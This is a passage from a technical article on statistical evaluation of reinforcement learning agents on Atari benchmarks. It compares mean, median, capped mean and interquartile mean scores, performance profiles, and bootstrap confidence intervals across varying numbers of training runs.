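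The capped mean is 100% for both Agent57 and MEME, although Agent57's median is 63% higher. Once an agent reaches the human level in every game, further progress can't raise its capped mean. Scores below 100% are ambiguous too. A capped mean of 90% could come from scoring 90% in every game, or from scoring zero in a tenth of the games and at least 100% in the rest. Reporting a low percentile as well resolves most of this ambiguity.

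### What "a few dominant games" means

Agarwal and colleagues read a mean that is large relative to the median and the IQM as a sign that a few high-scoring games dominate it. Their examples were the two agents with scores above 50 in James Bond. This reading is consistent with the results for MuZero, Agent57 and MEME because it concerns only an agent's highest-scoring games, which can dominate the mean whether or not the agent fails on others.

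Their rule needs the IQM because the median alone can't show how few games dominate, since nearly half the suite could share the excess. A method with five scores of 1 and four of 7.75 has a mean of 4.0 and a median of 1.0, the same as A and B. But its middle five scores average 3.7, while A's average 0.8. When the IQM is also low, most of the excess must come from the top quarter of the scores.

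The games that dominate the mean depend on the suite and the training budget. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that are relatively easy for agents and would inflate the mean on Atari 100k, where agents get two hours of play. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides that benchmark's 26 games into "agent-optimal" and "human-optimal". It classes Boxing, Krull, Crazy Climber, Gopher and Road Runner as agent-optimal, and Demon Attack as human-optimal. Yet after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play, Demon Attack was among the largest contributors to Rainbow's mean.

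The gap also depends partly on which games are in the suite. The six agents in the Agent57 comparison differ greatly in design and in how they fail, but their ratios of mean to median are all between 2.3 and 2.5. Strong agents tend to score very high in the games that allow it, so a gap that most strong agents share is weak evidence about any one agent.

### When only one of the two numbers rises

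Papers often report that a new method improves the mean but not the median, or the reverse. Three small changes to method A show what could lie behind such a result:

| Change to method A | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.00 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| The score of 30 rises to 39 | 5.00 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Both scores of 0 rise to 1 | 4.22 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| The score of 1 rises to 1.2 | 4.02 | 1.2 | 0.59 |

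A rise in the mean alone can come from a higher score on a game the agent already played extremely well, or from improvement on two games it had completely failed. Most readers would care more about the two failed games, but improving on them raises the mean by less than a quarter as much.

The size of a rise in the mean sometimes shows that part of it came from games in the upper half. A game that started at 0 or above and ended below the median can't have gained more than the median. Together, such games can therefore add at most about half the median to the mean. Any rise beyond that must have come from games in the upper half.

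Zhang and colleagues tested a setting in ANO that controls how far a training update should move the agent's policy. When they raised it from 0.2 to 0.3, the mean over 40 Atari games rose from 3.86 to 5.53, but the median fell from 0.81 to 0.61. Assuming no game scored below random play before the change, games below the new median can have contributed at most about 0.31 to the 1.67 rise in the mean, so at least four fifths of it came from the upper half. The standard deviation also nearly doubled, from 9.2 to 18.2, which is consistent with a few very high scores rising further.

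Two rival methods in the same experiments showed a similar pattern. Changing the corresponding setting of SPO from 0.2 to 0.3 raised its mean from 3.91 to 4.96 and lowered its median from 0.76 to 0.62. One PAPO setting had a higher mean and a lower median than the setting Zhang and colleagues chose as its best. Choosing settings by the mean would have produced agents that did worse in the typical game. For ANO and SPO, 0.2 is the better setting by both the median and the IQM.

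When the median rises and the mean barely changes, the improvement is probably near the middle of the ranking. In the last row of the table, a gain of 0.2 in one game raises the median by 20% and the mean by less than 1%. Better play in most games could produce this pattern, but so could a gain in a single game, especially in a small suite. The pattern can also occur when scores fall in the highest-scoring games, or when the agent starts to fail in games that were already below the median.

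The mean and median can also move together without any change in the failures. The Retrace variant of R2D2 uses a different formula for estimating future reward, and its mean and median are both about a quarter lower than the original's. But its capped mean is only 0.1 percentage points lower, and both agents beat the human reference in 52 games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues then added a controller that sets how far into the future the agent looks. This raised the mean by 55% and the median by 62%, and it also improved scores in the weak games, raising the 5th percentile from 48% to 93%. A reader could not tell from the mean and median alone which of the two changes affected the failures.

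### Wayfarer and DreamerV3 on ten hard games

In one paper, some agents switch order depending on whether they are ranked by mean or median, and their scores on individual games can explain why. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that discovers "options", which are skills lasting many steps that it can choose as if each were a single action. Lintunen and Machado tested it on ten Atari games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues chose for their difficult exploration or long delays between an action and its reward. They compared it with DreamerV3 and Rainbow, among others, after 200 million frames per game.

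These human-normalised scores are calculated from the average raw scores that Lintunen and Machado list for each game:

| Game | Wayfarer | DreamerV3 | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pong | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Freeway | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Surround | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Private Eye | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Beam Rider | 0.28 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
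| Solaris | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Pitfall! | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Skiing | −0.99 | −1.01 | 0.19 |
| **Mean** | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| **Median** | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| **Capped mean** | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

DreamerV3 has the higher mean, but Wayfarer has the higher median and capped mean. Beam Rider causes this reversal by giving DreamerV3 an advantage of 0.18 in the ten-game mean, while the other nine games together favour Wayfarer by 0.15. Lintunen and Machado also attribute DreamerV3's advantage to Beam Rider. But Wayfarer's weakness in that game contributes too. Rainbow, a much older agent, reached the human level there, while Wayfarer got only 28% of the way.

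Wayfarer's mean is below its median, as in method C. Lintunen and Machado conclude that a few poor results pull the mean down and that the agent "performs robustly otherwise". The mean does reflect some low scores, the lowest of them in Skiing. But Solaris, Pitfall! and Beam Rider are also below 0.3, which leaves four of the ten games far below the human level, a lot to treat as outliers.

Skiing also shows a weakness of the capped mean. Wayfarer and DreamerV3 both scored about as far below random play as the human scored above it. The capped mean counts these scores as 0, the same as random play, which makes both agents look better relative to Rainbow than they should.

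Rainbow has the highest ratio of mean to median of the three, about 3.7, although none of its scores is above 1.18. The ratio is large because Rainbow did well in four games but made almost no progress in six, which left its median close to 0. The difference between its mean and median is only 0.35. On a set of games this hard, the difference is a more reliable sign of very high scores than the ratio.

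A median over ten games is also easier to move than a median over 57. Wayfarer's median is halfway between its scores in Private Eye (0.49) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.88). If it had scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, its median would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.39, slightly below DreamerV3's. By contrast, the scores on either side of Rainbow's 57-game median were close to it.

The choice of games limits how far the comparison applies to Atari in general. The gaps are so small because the set leaves out Video Pinball, Atlantis and most of the other games that produce enormous scores. It does include Beam Rider, where MuZero scored 27,469%. A score that high would add more than 2,700 percentage points to the mean of a ten-game set. The agents also trained under different conditions. Wayfarer learned from one copy of the game, DreamerV3 learned from several in parallel, and Rainbow had easier settings,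 including a smaller choice of actions. Lintunen and Machado claim only that Wayfarer matches DreamerV3 on these games, and the split between the mean and the median doesn't support a stronger claim.

They also trained Wayfarer without its options, for 100 million frames and with three runs per game. Options multiplied the median by 2.51, the IQM by 1.44 and the mean by only 1.21. The median of ten games depends on just the middle two scores, so one or two games moving up through the middle of the ranking could account for much of the 2.51. The smaller gains in the mean and the IQM suggest that options help, but by less than the median implies.

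## Performance profiles: the whole distribution behind the two numbers

A performance profile is a curve showing the fraction of a method's normalised scores above each threshold τ. It can distinguish methods with the same mean and median, such as the invented methods A and B, which each have nine scores with a mean of 4.0 and a median of 1.0.

### Building and reading a profile

To draw the curve, choose a threshold and count. Five of A's nine scores are above 0.5, so A's curve has a height of 5/9 there, while B's has a height of 9/9. At a threshold of 1, both methods have four scores left and both curves are at 4/9. Other thresholds fill in the rest:

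| Threshold τ | A: scores above τ | B: scores above τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| 0.5 | 5/9 | 9/9 |
| 0.95 | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 1.4 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 20 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The median is the threshold at which the curve crosses one half. For both methods this happens at 1.

If no score is below 0, the area under the curve equals the mean. Each score x adds 1/9 to the height of the curve from 0 up to x, so it contributes a strip of area x/9, and the nine strips add up to the mean. Beyond a threshold of 2, only the strip for A's score of 30 is left. This remaining part is 1/9 high and 28 long, and its area of 3.1 is more than three quarters of A's mean. A large gap between mean and median therefore appears as a long, thin tail on the right. Failures appear on the left, where A's curve has already dropped to 5/9 at a threshold of 0.5.

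The profile also shows the excess above the median and the shortfall below it separately. Averaged over the games, the excess is the area under the curve to the right of the median, and the shortfall is the area between the curve and a height of 1 to the left of the median. The excess is 3.41 for A and 3.04 for B, and the shortfall is 0.41 for A and 0.04 for B. The area under the curve between scores of 0 and 1 is the capped mean.

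The area under the profile to the right of 0 is larger than the mean when some scores are negative. On the ten hard games, Wayfarer's area is 0.64, but its mean is 0.54 because its score of −0.99 in Skiing subtracts 0.10.

### From solver times to Atari scores

Dolan and Moré introduced the method in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002) to compare solvers, programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. They divided each solver's time on a problem by the fastest time of any solver on that problem. A solver's profile shows the share of problems it finishes within τ times the fastest time. Low ratios are good, so this curve rises from left to right, whereas an Atari profile falls. Its height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and the height at which it levels off is the share it solved at all.

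Their reasons resemble the complaints about Atari means. A few very hard problems can dominate the average time, and to compute an average, researchers must drop every problem that some solver failed, which puts the most reliable solvers at a disadvantage. In a profile over n problems, one problem can change the height by at most 1/n. On Atari 57 that is 1.8 percentage points, even for Video Pinball, which added 644 percentage points to Rainbow's mean.

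Dolan and Moré also found quartiles inadequate. In one of their tests, the solver LOQO had a better median ratio than MINOS (1 against 2.4) but a worse third quartile (13.9 against 4.3). These figures don't show where between the median and the third quartile MINOS overtakes LOQO.

A decade later, Bellemare and colleagues plotted a "score distribution" for Atari and described it as a generalisation of the median. One version normalised scores against the scripted players, so the curve's height at 1 showed the share of games in which an agent matched or beat the best of them.

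A fixed reference avoids a weakness of the original method, in which every curve depends on the other solvers in the comparison. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, demonstrated this with three solvers and five problems:

| Time taken | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
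| Solver B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Solver C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Solver B is within a factor of 2 of the fastest time on two problems and Solver C on three, so C looks better. If Solver A is removed, B is within a factor of 2 on all five problems and C still on three, so B now looks better, although neither solver has changed. Gould and Scott saw the same reversal in a real test on 207 problems. Researchers in optimisation still work around this limitation. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (Fasano, Piermarini and Roma, 2026) repeats that performance profiles can't rank two solvers when neither is the best.

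Human-normalised profiles don't have this problem, because a method's curve stays the same whichever other methods are in the comparison. The problem returns when researchers normalise by the best score in the comparison. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) does this in its profiles for 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, where 1 is the best observed score on each task. Adding a stronger method would lower the other methods' curves. These curves also end at 1, so they can't have the long tail that shows very high scores.

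The next step was to show uncertainty. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) recommended plotting the distribution of a method's results on each environment with 95% confidence intervals, and swapped the axes so that a higher curve still meant better performance. A year later, Agarwal and colleagues proposed profiles for a whole suite of environments, with a shaded band around each curve to show how much the curve might change with new runs.

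### Counting runs or counting games

Bellemare and colleagues counted games, using one average score for each. Agarwal and colleagues preferred to count runs. With M games and N runs of each, the two curves are:

pooled-run curve at τ = (number of the M × N runs that score above τ) / (M × N)

task-mean curve at τ = (number of the M task means above τ) / M

Suppose each run of a method on one game has a 20% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0. At a threshold of 1, the game gets one fifth of full credit on average in the pooled-run curve, however many runs there are. In the task-mean curve it gets either full credit or none, and the chance of full credit depends on the number of runs. With one run the chance is 20%. With five runs it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, because a single success lifts the task mean to 2. With 50 runs it is about 95%.

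The pooled-run curve is therefore an unbiased estimate of the underlying distribution of runs:

F(τ) = [P(X₁ > τ) + P(X₂ > τ) + … + P(X_M > τ)] / M

Here X₁ is the score of a random run on the first game, and so on. (Agarwal and colleagues' paper misprints the factor in this formula as 1/N. It has to be 1/M, because the sum runs over the games.) The task-mean curve is a biased estimate of F, and the bias depends on the number of runs. It shows instead in how many games the method's average score exceeds τ. The pooled-run curve is more useful to someone who will train an agent only once, because a method can average 2 on a game even when four runs out of five score zero.

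The pooled-run curve also moves in smaller steps. A single run can change it by at most 1/(MN), but changes the task-mean curve by 1/M if it pushes a task's mean across the threshold. On Atari 100k with five runs per game, these steps are 0.8 and 3.8 percentage points. The pooled-run curve usually varies less between experiments too. In the example above, with five runs, the standard deviation of the game's credit is 0.18 when counting runs and 0.47 when counting task means. The task-mean curve can vary less at thresholds far from a game's average, because the task mean almost always falls on the same side of them.

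The two curves can cross one half at different scores. If every game has two runs at 0 and one at 6, every task mean is 2, so the task-mean curve crosses at 2. The pooled-run curve crosses at 0 because two thirds of the runs scored 0. *RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2021) explains that a profile reaches one half at the median score, but on its curves that is the median of all runs, not the usual median of task means. The areas under the two curves are equal if every game has the same number of runs and no score is negative.

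Profiles that count games and profiles that count runs are both still in use, under similar names. *Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) counts games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* follows Agarwal and colleagues in counting runs, and adds a profile of 26 games with five runs each to its IQM results. *MINT* (2026) includes both kinds. On Atari 100k, its method has fewer scores above low thresholds than the earlier agent DrQ, but more above high ones. This pattern appears in both profiles, so averaging the runs didn't create it.

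### When one curve lies above another

If one method's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, and higher at some, the first method stochastically dominates the second. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) explains that the dominant method therefore reaches any given score in at least as large a share of runs. The dominant method must also have the higher mean, and its median can't be lower.

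Two curves must therefore cross whenever one method has the higher mean and the other has the higher median. This happens with Gorila and Double DQN, and with DreamerV3 and Wayfarer on the ten hard games. Two different curves must also cross if their methods have the same mean, as A and B do.

Kooi and colleagues give final scores on all 57 games for three versions of an agent called PQN, after 200 million frames and five runs per game. One is the original. The second has ResNet-15, a deeper and widely used network for processing the screen, and the third has their own network, Hadamax. Normalising their scores with the references of Gruslys and colleagues gives these counts:

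| Threshold τ | PQN: games above τ | PQN with ResNet-15: games above τ | PQN with Hadamax: games above τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 48 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| 2 | 27 | 29 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 20 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

The Hadamax version very nearly dominates the original. Its curve is lower only at some thresholds below 0.1, and never by more than one game. *deep-significance* (2022) calls strict dominance too demanding for practical use and recommends "almost stochastic order", which allows limited crossing. This comparison shows why, since a tiny difference between two near-zero scores is enough to break strict dominance.

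An algorithm whose curve is highest throughout can still lose individual games. The original PQN beats the Hadamax version in 12 of the 57 games, including Atlantis and Up'n Down. Dolan and Moré gave the same warning about LOQO, whose curve was highest throughout their full test although it was the fastest solver on only about 58% of the problems.

The profiles of the original and the ResNet-15 version cross several times. ResNet-15 has the higher median, 2.27 against 1.79, because it has more games above 2, but the original has the higher mean, 12.8 against 10.5, because it has more games above 10. Agarwal and Castro say that profiles often intersect because a method rarely beats another on every task. Losing a few games makes a crossing possible but not inevitable, as the Hadamax version shows.

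Agarwal and colleagues found a simpler crossing on Atari 200M between the curves of Rainbow and IQN, an agent that learns the range of possible future rewards instead of only their average. IQN's curve is higher at thresholds of 2 and above, so more of its runs at least double the human reference. Rainbow's curve is higher at lower thresholds because more of its runs reach modest scores. Which agent is better depends on whether very high scores or fewer weak results matter more.

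### What the curves leave out

The scale of the horizontal axis affects which part of the distribution a reader can see. On a linear axis long enough to include the Hadamax version's score of 359 in Video Pinball, the range from random play to human level would take up less than 0.3% of the width, so a reader would see the tail but almost no detail in the scores below human level.

Dolan and Moré had the same difficulty with time ratios that went above 1,000. They drew separate graphs for short and long ranges, then one with a logarithmic axis, which showed everything but was harder to interpret. A logarithmic axis gives an improvement from 1 to 10 the same width as one from 10 to 100. The visible area under the curve no longer equals the mean, and scores of 0 or below have no place on the axis. Cutting the axis off at a score of, say, 8 treats higher scores as irrelevant. None of these choices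 is wrong in itself, but each can change which method appears to be ahead.

A profile also doesn't show which games the scores came from. The original PQN and the ResNet-15 version both beat the human reference in 40 games, so their curves meet at a threshold of 1. But only the original fell short in Alien, Seaquest and Surround, and only ResNet-15 fell short in Beam Rider, Enduro and Freeway. In Seaquest, ResNet-15 scored 43,560 and the original 11,554; in Enduro, the original scored 2,285 and ResNet-15 463. The curves would be identical if each version had earned the same normalized scores in different games, so anyone choosing an agent for a particular kind of game still needs the full table.

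### A profile built from significance tests

Recht (2018), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning with Performance Profiles*, tried to avoid human references altogether. Recht wanted to know whether DQN was better than Blob-PROST, a much simpler learner that uses hand-designed features of the screen. The available results were means and standard deviations, with only five runs per game for DQN.

For each game, Recht gave the method with the higher mean a distance of 0. The other method's distance came from a Welch t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for different amounts of variation. The resulting curve shows how often a method had the higher mean or was close enough that the test couldn't rule it out as the best. Because the test measures the difference in means relative to the variation between runs, Pong and Video Pinball count equally.

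With equal training, the curves for DQN and Blob-PROST lay almost on top of each other and crossed repeatedly. Recht concluded that the two were "essentially indistinguishable". When Blob-PROST trained on 200 million frames and DQN on only 10 million, the curves separated clearly.

Recht conceded that the t-test assumes normally distributed scores, which Atari runs don't produce, and asked researchers to publish every run so that others could use better tests. A more serious problem is that, with so few runs, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. With five runs per method and equal variation, two averages must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 50 runs, 0.4 standard deviations would be enough, so a large experiment could detect a difference that a small one missed.

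Once a difference is clear, the test also ignores its size. Bellemare and colleagues, who had used Welch tests game by game, cautioned that such comparisons tend to magnify small but significant differences. Because Recht measured distance from the best method, adding a third method could change the order of the other two, as in Gould and Scott's example.

Profiles that cross repeatedly don't show that two algorithms are equivalent either. The profiles of PQN and its ResNet-15 version cross several times, yet one scores about four times as much as the other in Seaquest and about a fifth as much in Enduro. Recht's curves suggest that DQN's advantage over hand-designed features was less consistent than its reputation implied, but five runs per game are too few to show that DQN had no advantage.

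## How few training runs blur both numbers

Recht could not tell from five runs per game whether DQN was better than a simpler learner, yet five is a normal number in this field. If a research group repeated all its training runs on the same games, it would get a different mean and median. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the published values from the true mean and true median, which unlimited runs would give. A published value is one draw from a distribution of possible values, and a point estimate alone does not show how wide that distribution is.

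### Why researchers use so few runs

Researchers use few runs mainly because training takes so much computation. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of training on a graphics processor. Atari 100k takes much less computation, but most papers on it up to 2021 also used three or five runs per game, and only a few used 10 or 20. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) still used three runs per game to test RL-D², an agent that chooses several actions at once, on 56 Atari games.

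Extra runs also reduce the noise slowly. If σ(m) is the standard deviation of single-run scores on game m, the standard deviation of the mean score is:

√[σ(1)² + σ(2)² + … + σ(M)²] / (M × √N)

Halving the noise in the mean therefore takes four times as many runs. Each game's variation is squared before it is added, so most of the noise comes from the games that vary most, and on Atari these are often the games with the highest scores. Ma and colleagues list RL-D²'s score in Video Pinball as 545,380, plus or minus 76,910. The human beat random play there by only 1,411 points, so this variation changes the human-normalized score by about 55. That moves the 56-game mean by almost 1 but doesn't affect the median.

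Having few runs also makes it hard to tell how large the noise is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must learn under safety constraints, includes a test with 20 runs on each of eight tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, extended above and below the average score by about 90% of that score. This fell to about 40% with three runs and 22% with five. But on two of the tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

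### An experiment with 100 runs per game

Agarwal and colleagues measured the variation on Atari 100k. They tested five published methods that build on Rainbow (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) and DrQ(ε), a variant of DrQ that acts at random less often. They trained each method 100 times on each of the 26 games, for a total of 15,600 runs of three to five hours each. Each run's score was the trained agent's average over 100 episodes.

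Agarwal and colleagues then drew smaller sets of N runs at random from the 100, with replacement, and calculated the median of each set. They drew 100,000 sets for each N to see how much a median from five or ten runs would change from one experiment to the next. They found that a reliable median takes closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 researchers commonly assumed, and that the uncertainty was still substantial at 50.

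Another test measured how large an improvement must be before the median reliably shows it. It compared two separate sets of SPR runs, after raising all the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100, or 2,600 training runs for each method. Even 100 runs per game looks like too few, since the medians of two sets that size could differ by 20% with no real improvement. The interquartile mean needed fewer runs.

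### Why the sample median is biased

Averaged over many repeated experiments, the mean score equals the true mean, because it is an average of task means that are each correct on average. The median score uses the same task means, but its average over repeated experiments need not equal the true median.

Suppose a method always scores 0.2 in one game and 1.0 in another. In a third game it scores either 0 or 1 with equal chances, so its true average there is 0.5. The true median across the three games is also 0.5. With one run per game, the sample median is 0.2 if the third game scores 0 and 1.0 if it scores 1. The sample median is therefore 0.6 on average, which is 0.1 too high.

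The two constant scores limit how far the median can move, and the lower limit is closer to 0.5 than the upper one. If the constant scores were 0 and 0.8, the average median would be 0.4 and the bias would be downward. With five runs per game, the average median in the original example is 0.506, so the bias almost disappears.

Agarwal and colleagues found that DER's scores in most of the 26 games were skewed, had a long tail or clustered around several values. If an agent succeeds at a game in only one run out of five on average, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all fail, and the game will then rank too low.

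The size and direction of the bias depend on the method, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison. SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs per game, which is about 36% of its average lead of 0.08 over DrQ(ε). With three runs, the shift was 0.05, compared with 0.006 for the interquartile mean. Researchers who copy another method's median from an older paper may be comparing numbers with different biases. Averaging many five-run experiments wouldn't help, since each has the same expected bias.

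### The stratified bootstrap

Few researchers can afford 100 runs per game. The bootstrap estimates the variation from the runs they already have, by treating those runs as a stand-in for all the runs that the method could produce. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified version, which keeps the games separate:

1. In each game, draw N runs at random from that game's N runs. Every draw is from the full set, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all.
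2. Calculate the task means from the drawn runs, and then the mean and median scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Sort the resulting means and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval. Do the same for the medians.

Here is an example with three games, three runs per game and three of the possible resamples:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Mean | Median |
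|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original runs | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.6, 1.2, 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Resample 1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 3.0, 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Resample 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Resample 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2, 1.2, 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Each game has 27 equally likely draws of three runs, so there are 27³ = 19,683 resamples, few enough for a computer to list them all. The 95% interval is 0.47 to 1.24 for the mean and 0.40 to 0.90 for the median.

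The mean's interval is wide largely because of the single run that scored 3.0. The median's interval spans the lowest to the highest score in Game 2. It can't be wider, because resamples contain only scores from the original runs. If the method sometimes scored 0 in Game 2 but happened not to in these three runs, the interval would not reflect that.

Runs have to be drawn separately for each game because a real repetition of the experiment would have three runs of every game. If they were drawn from all the games pooled together, some resamples would contain five runs of Game 3 and none of Game 1, and the uneven mix would distort the interval.

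A real suite has too many possible resamples to list, so researchers draw a random selection. Agarwal et al. and Ma et al. both used 50,000. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) recommends 10,000 for routine work and more when accuracy matters. Additional resamples make the ends of the interval more stable, but they add no information about the method. Hesterberg also stresses that the resampled values centre on the observed result rather than the true one, so resampling doesn't improve the estimate or correct a biased median.

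### When two intervals overlap

Two methods can differ even when their intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap as a sign that they don't. Suppose the methods have means of 0.60 and 0.75, and each interval extends 0.10 to either side. The intervals overlap between 0.65 and 0.70. For both true means to equal some value in that range, the first estimate would have to be far too low and the second far too high, and both errors are unlikely to happen together. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the interval for the difference extends √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14 to either side of 0.15, so it runs from 0.01 to 0.29 and excludes zero.

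To get a bootstrap interval for the difference between two methods, researchers repeatedly resample both methods' runs, subtract one aggregate score from the other, and take the percentiles of the differences. With five runs per game on Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that DrQ(ε) improved on DER's median by between 0.01 and 0.21. The improvement is probably real, but it could be tiny or very large. For SPR over DrQ, the interval was −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs couldn't show which was better.

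As in Recht's comparison, two methods may differ even when a study finds no clear difference between them. For example, SPR's improvement over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but became significant with more.

### How often the intervals are right

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value when researchers repeat an experiment many times. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER another 100 times per game and treated the result from all 200 runs as the true value. They drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, calculated an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the 200-run value.

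With about ten or more runs per game, the percentile method described above had good coverage for both the median and the interquartile mean. It did better than three other versions of the bootstrap that were more elaborate. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow. Intervals for a single game were much less reliable and needed at least 20 to 30 runs.

Part of the reason is that, with three runs of one game, the percentile interval extends from the lowest score to the highest, as in the example. It misses the true average when all three scores are above that average or all three are below it. For a symmetric distribution, this happens a quarter of the time, so a supposed 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

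Combining many games helps because unusually close agreement in one game offsets unusually wide variation in another. But it doesn't remove all of the error. Hesterberg explains that bootstrap distributions for a mean are too narrow by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and that in stratified sampling n is the number of observations in each group, not the total. On Atari, n is the number of runs per game. Three runs in each of 26 games make 78 scores, but the factor is still √(2/3), or 0.82. If the mean score is roughly normal and many games contribute to its variation, the factor implies the following coverage:

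| Runs per game | Interval width compared with the correct width | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 83% |
| 3 | 82% | 89% |
| 5 | 89% | 92% |
| 10 | 95% | 94% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

These figures fit the finding that ten runs are adequate and three are not, but they are too favourable for a mean that depends on one or two games. If nearly all of the variation came from Video Pinball, coverage with three runs would be closer to the 75% for a single game.

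Overly narrow intervals matter little when the difference is large. Ma and colleagues report a mean of 31.33 for RL-D², with an interval of 29.74 to 33.00. Correcting for the narrowness widens the interval to roughly 29.4 to 33.4, still far above the next best mean of 18.01. When scores are closer, other evidence helps too. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares two ways of training agents in three environments, with three runs each. The bootstrap intervals for the difference all exclude zero, but the paper notes that their coverage is only approximate with three runs. It treats the new method's better results in all nine comparisons as stronger evidence.

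### Why another study called for 100 runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They advise researchers not to rely on bootstrap intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs per method and environment. They used small environments such as cart-pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, because these are cheap enough to run hundreds of thousands of times. Their test differs from the one on Atari 100k in several ways:

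| | Atari 100k test | Small-environment test |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 1 | 8 |
| Tasks | 26 games | 14 environments |
| Runs used as the truth | 200 per game | About 334,000 per method and environment |
| Score scale | Fixed random and human references | Relative to the average scores of the methods in the test |
| Aggregate | Median, mean and interquartile mean | Weighted mean |
| Requirement | One interval contains the true value | All eight intervals contain their true values |

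Jordan and colleagues created 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs, and counted how often at least one of the eight intervals failed. When every environment and reference method had equal weight, the failure rate fell to the intended 5% only above 100 runs according to their text, although the plot's caption gives 50. They also tried weights chosen so that no method could rank first merely because the weighting favoured it. With these weights, the intervals were reliable with far fewer runs, but only because they were too wide to separate the methods.

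Part of the difference arises because all eight intervals must hold at once. If eight independent intervals each have 95% coverage, all of them are right only 66% of the time. Jordan and colleagues compensated by making each interval much wider, with an error rate of 5% divided by 112, the number of method–environment pairs. With 10,000 resamples, each end of such an interval depends on the two or three most extreme resamples, and ten runs provide very little information about extremes.

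Their much larger set of runs also contains rare outcomes. If a method fails once in 100 runs, an experiment with ten runs misses the failure 90% of the time, and resampling those ten runs can't reveal it. Some of their methods use a random step size, which adds variation between runs.

Normalizing scores adds more uncertainty when the reference score is itself an estimate. On Atari, the human and random reference scores are constants, but Jordan and colleagues divided each method's score by another method's average, which they had to estimate from the same few runs. When that average is close to the minimum possible score, a small error in it can change the ratio a lot.

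Neither group repeated the other's test while changing only one thing, so it isn't clear how much each difference between the tests matters. But the results are compatible. Ten runs per game can give a usable interval for one method's aggregate score on a suite like Atari 100k, while ranking eight methods reliably takes many more. Jordan and colleagues found that identifying the best method could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless it was clearly ahead everywhere.

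On Atari, this would take an infeasible amount of computation. Jordan and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should supplement benchmark scores with controlled experiments on how a method works. In their survey of 144 reinforcement learning papers from a 2022 conference, 91% compared methods on benchmarks, but only 35% included such experiments.

### The same games or other games

Even an accurate interval for new runs can depend on a single game. Ma and colleagues compared an agent called IMPALA with IMPALA-Macro, a version that chooses several actions at once:

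| Agent | Mean (95% interval) | Median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 16.55 (16.07 to 17.07) | 2.33 (2.30 to 2.37) |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 (17.88 to 18.15) | 2.36 (2.22 to 2.45) |

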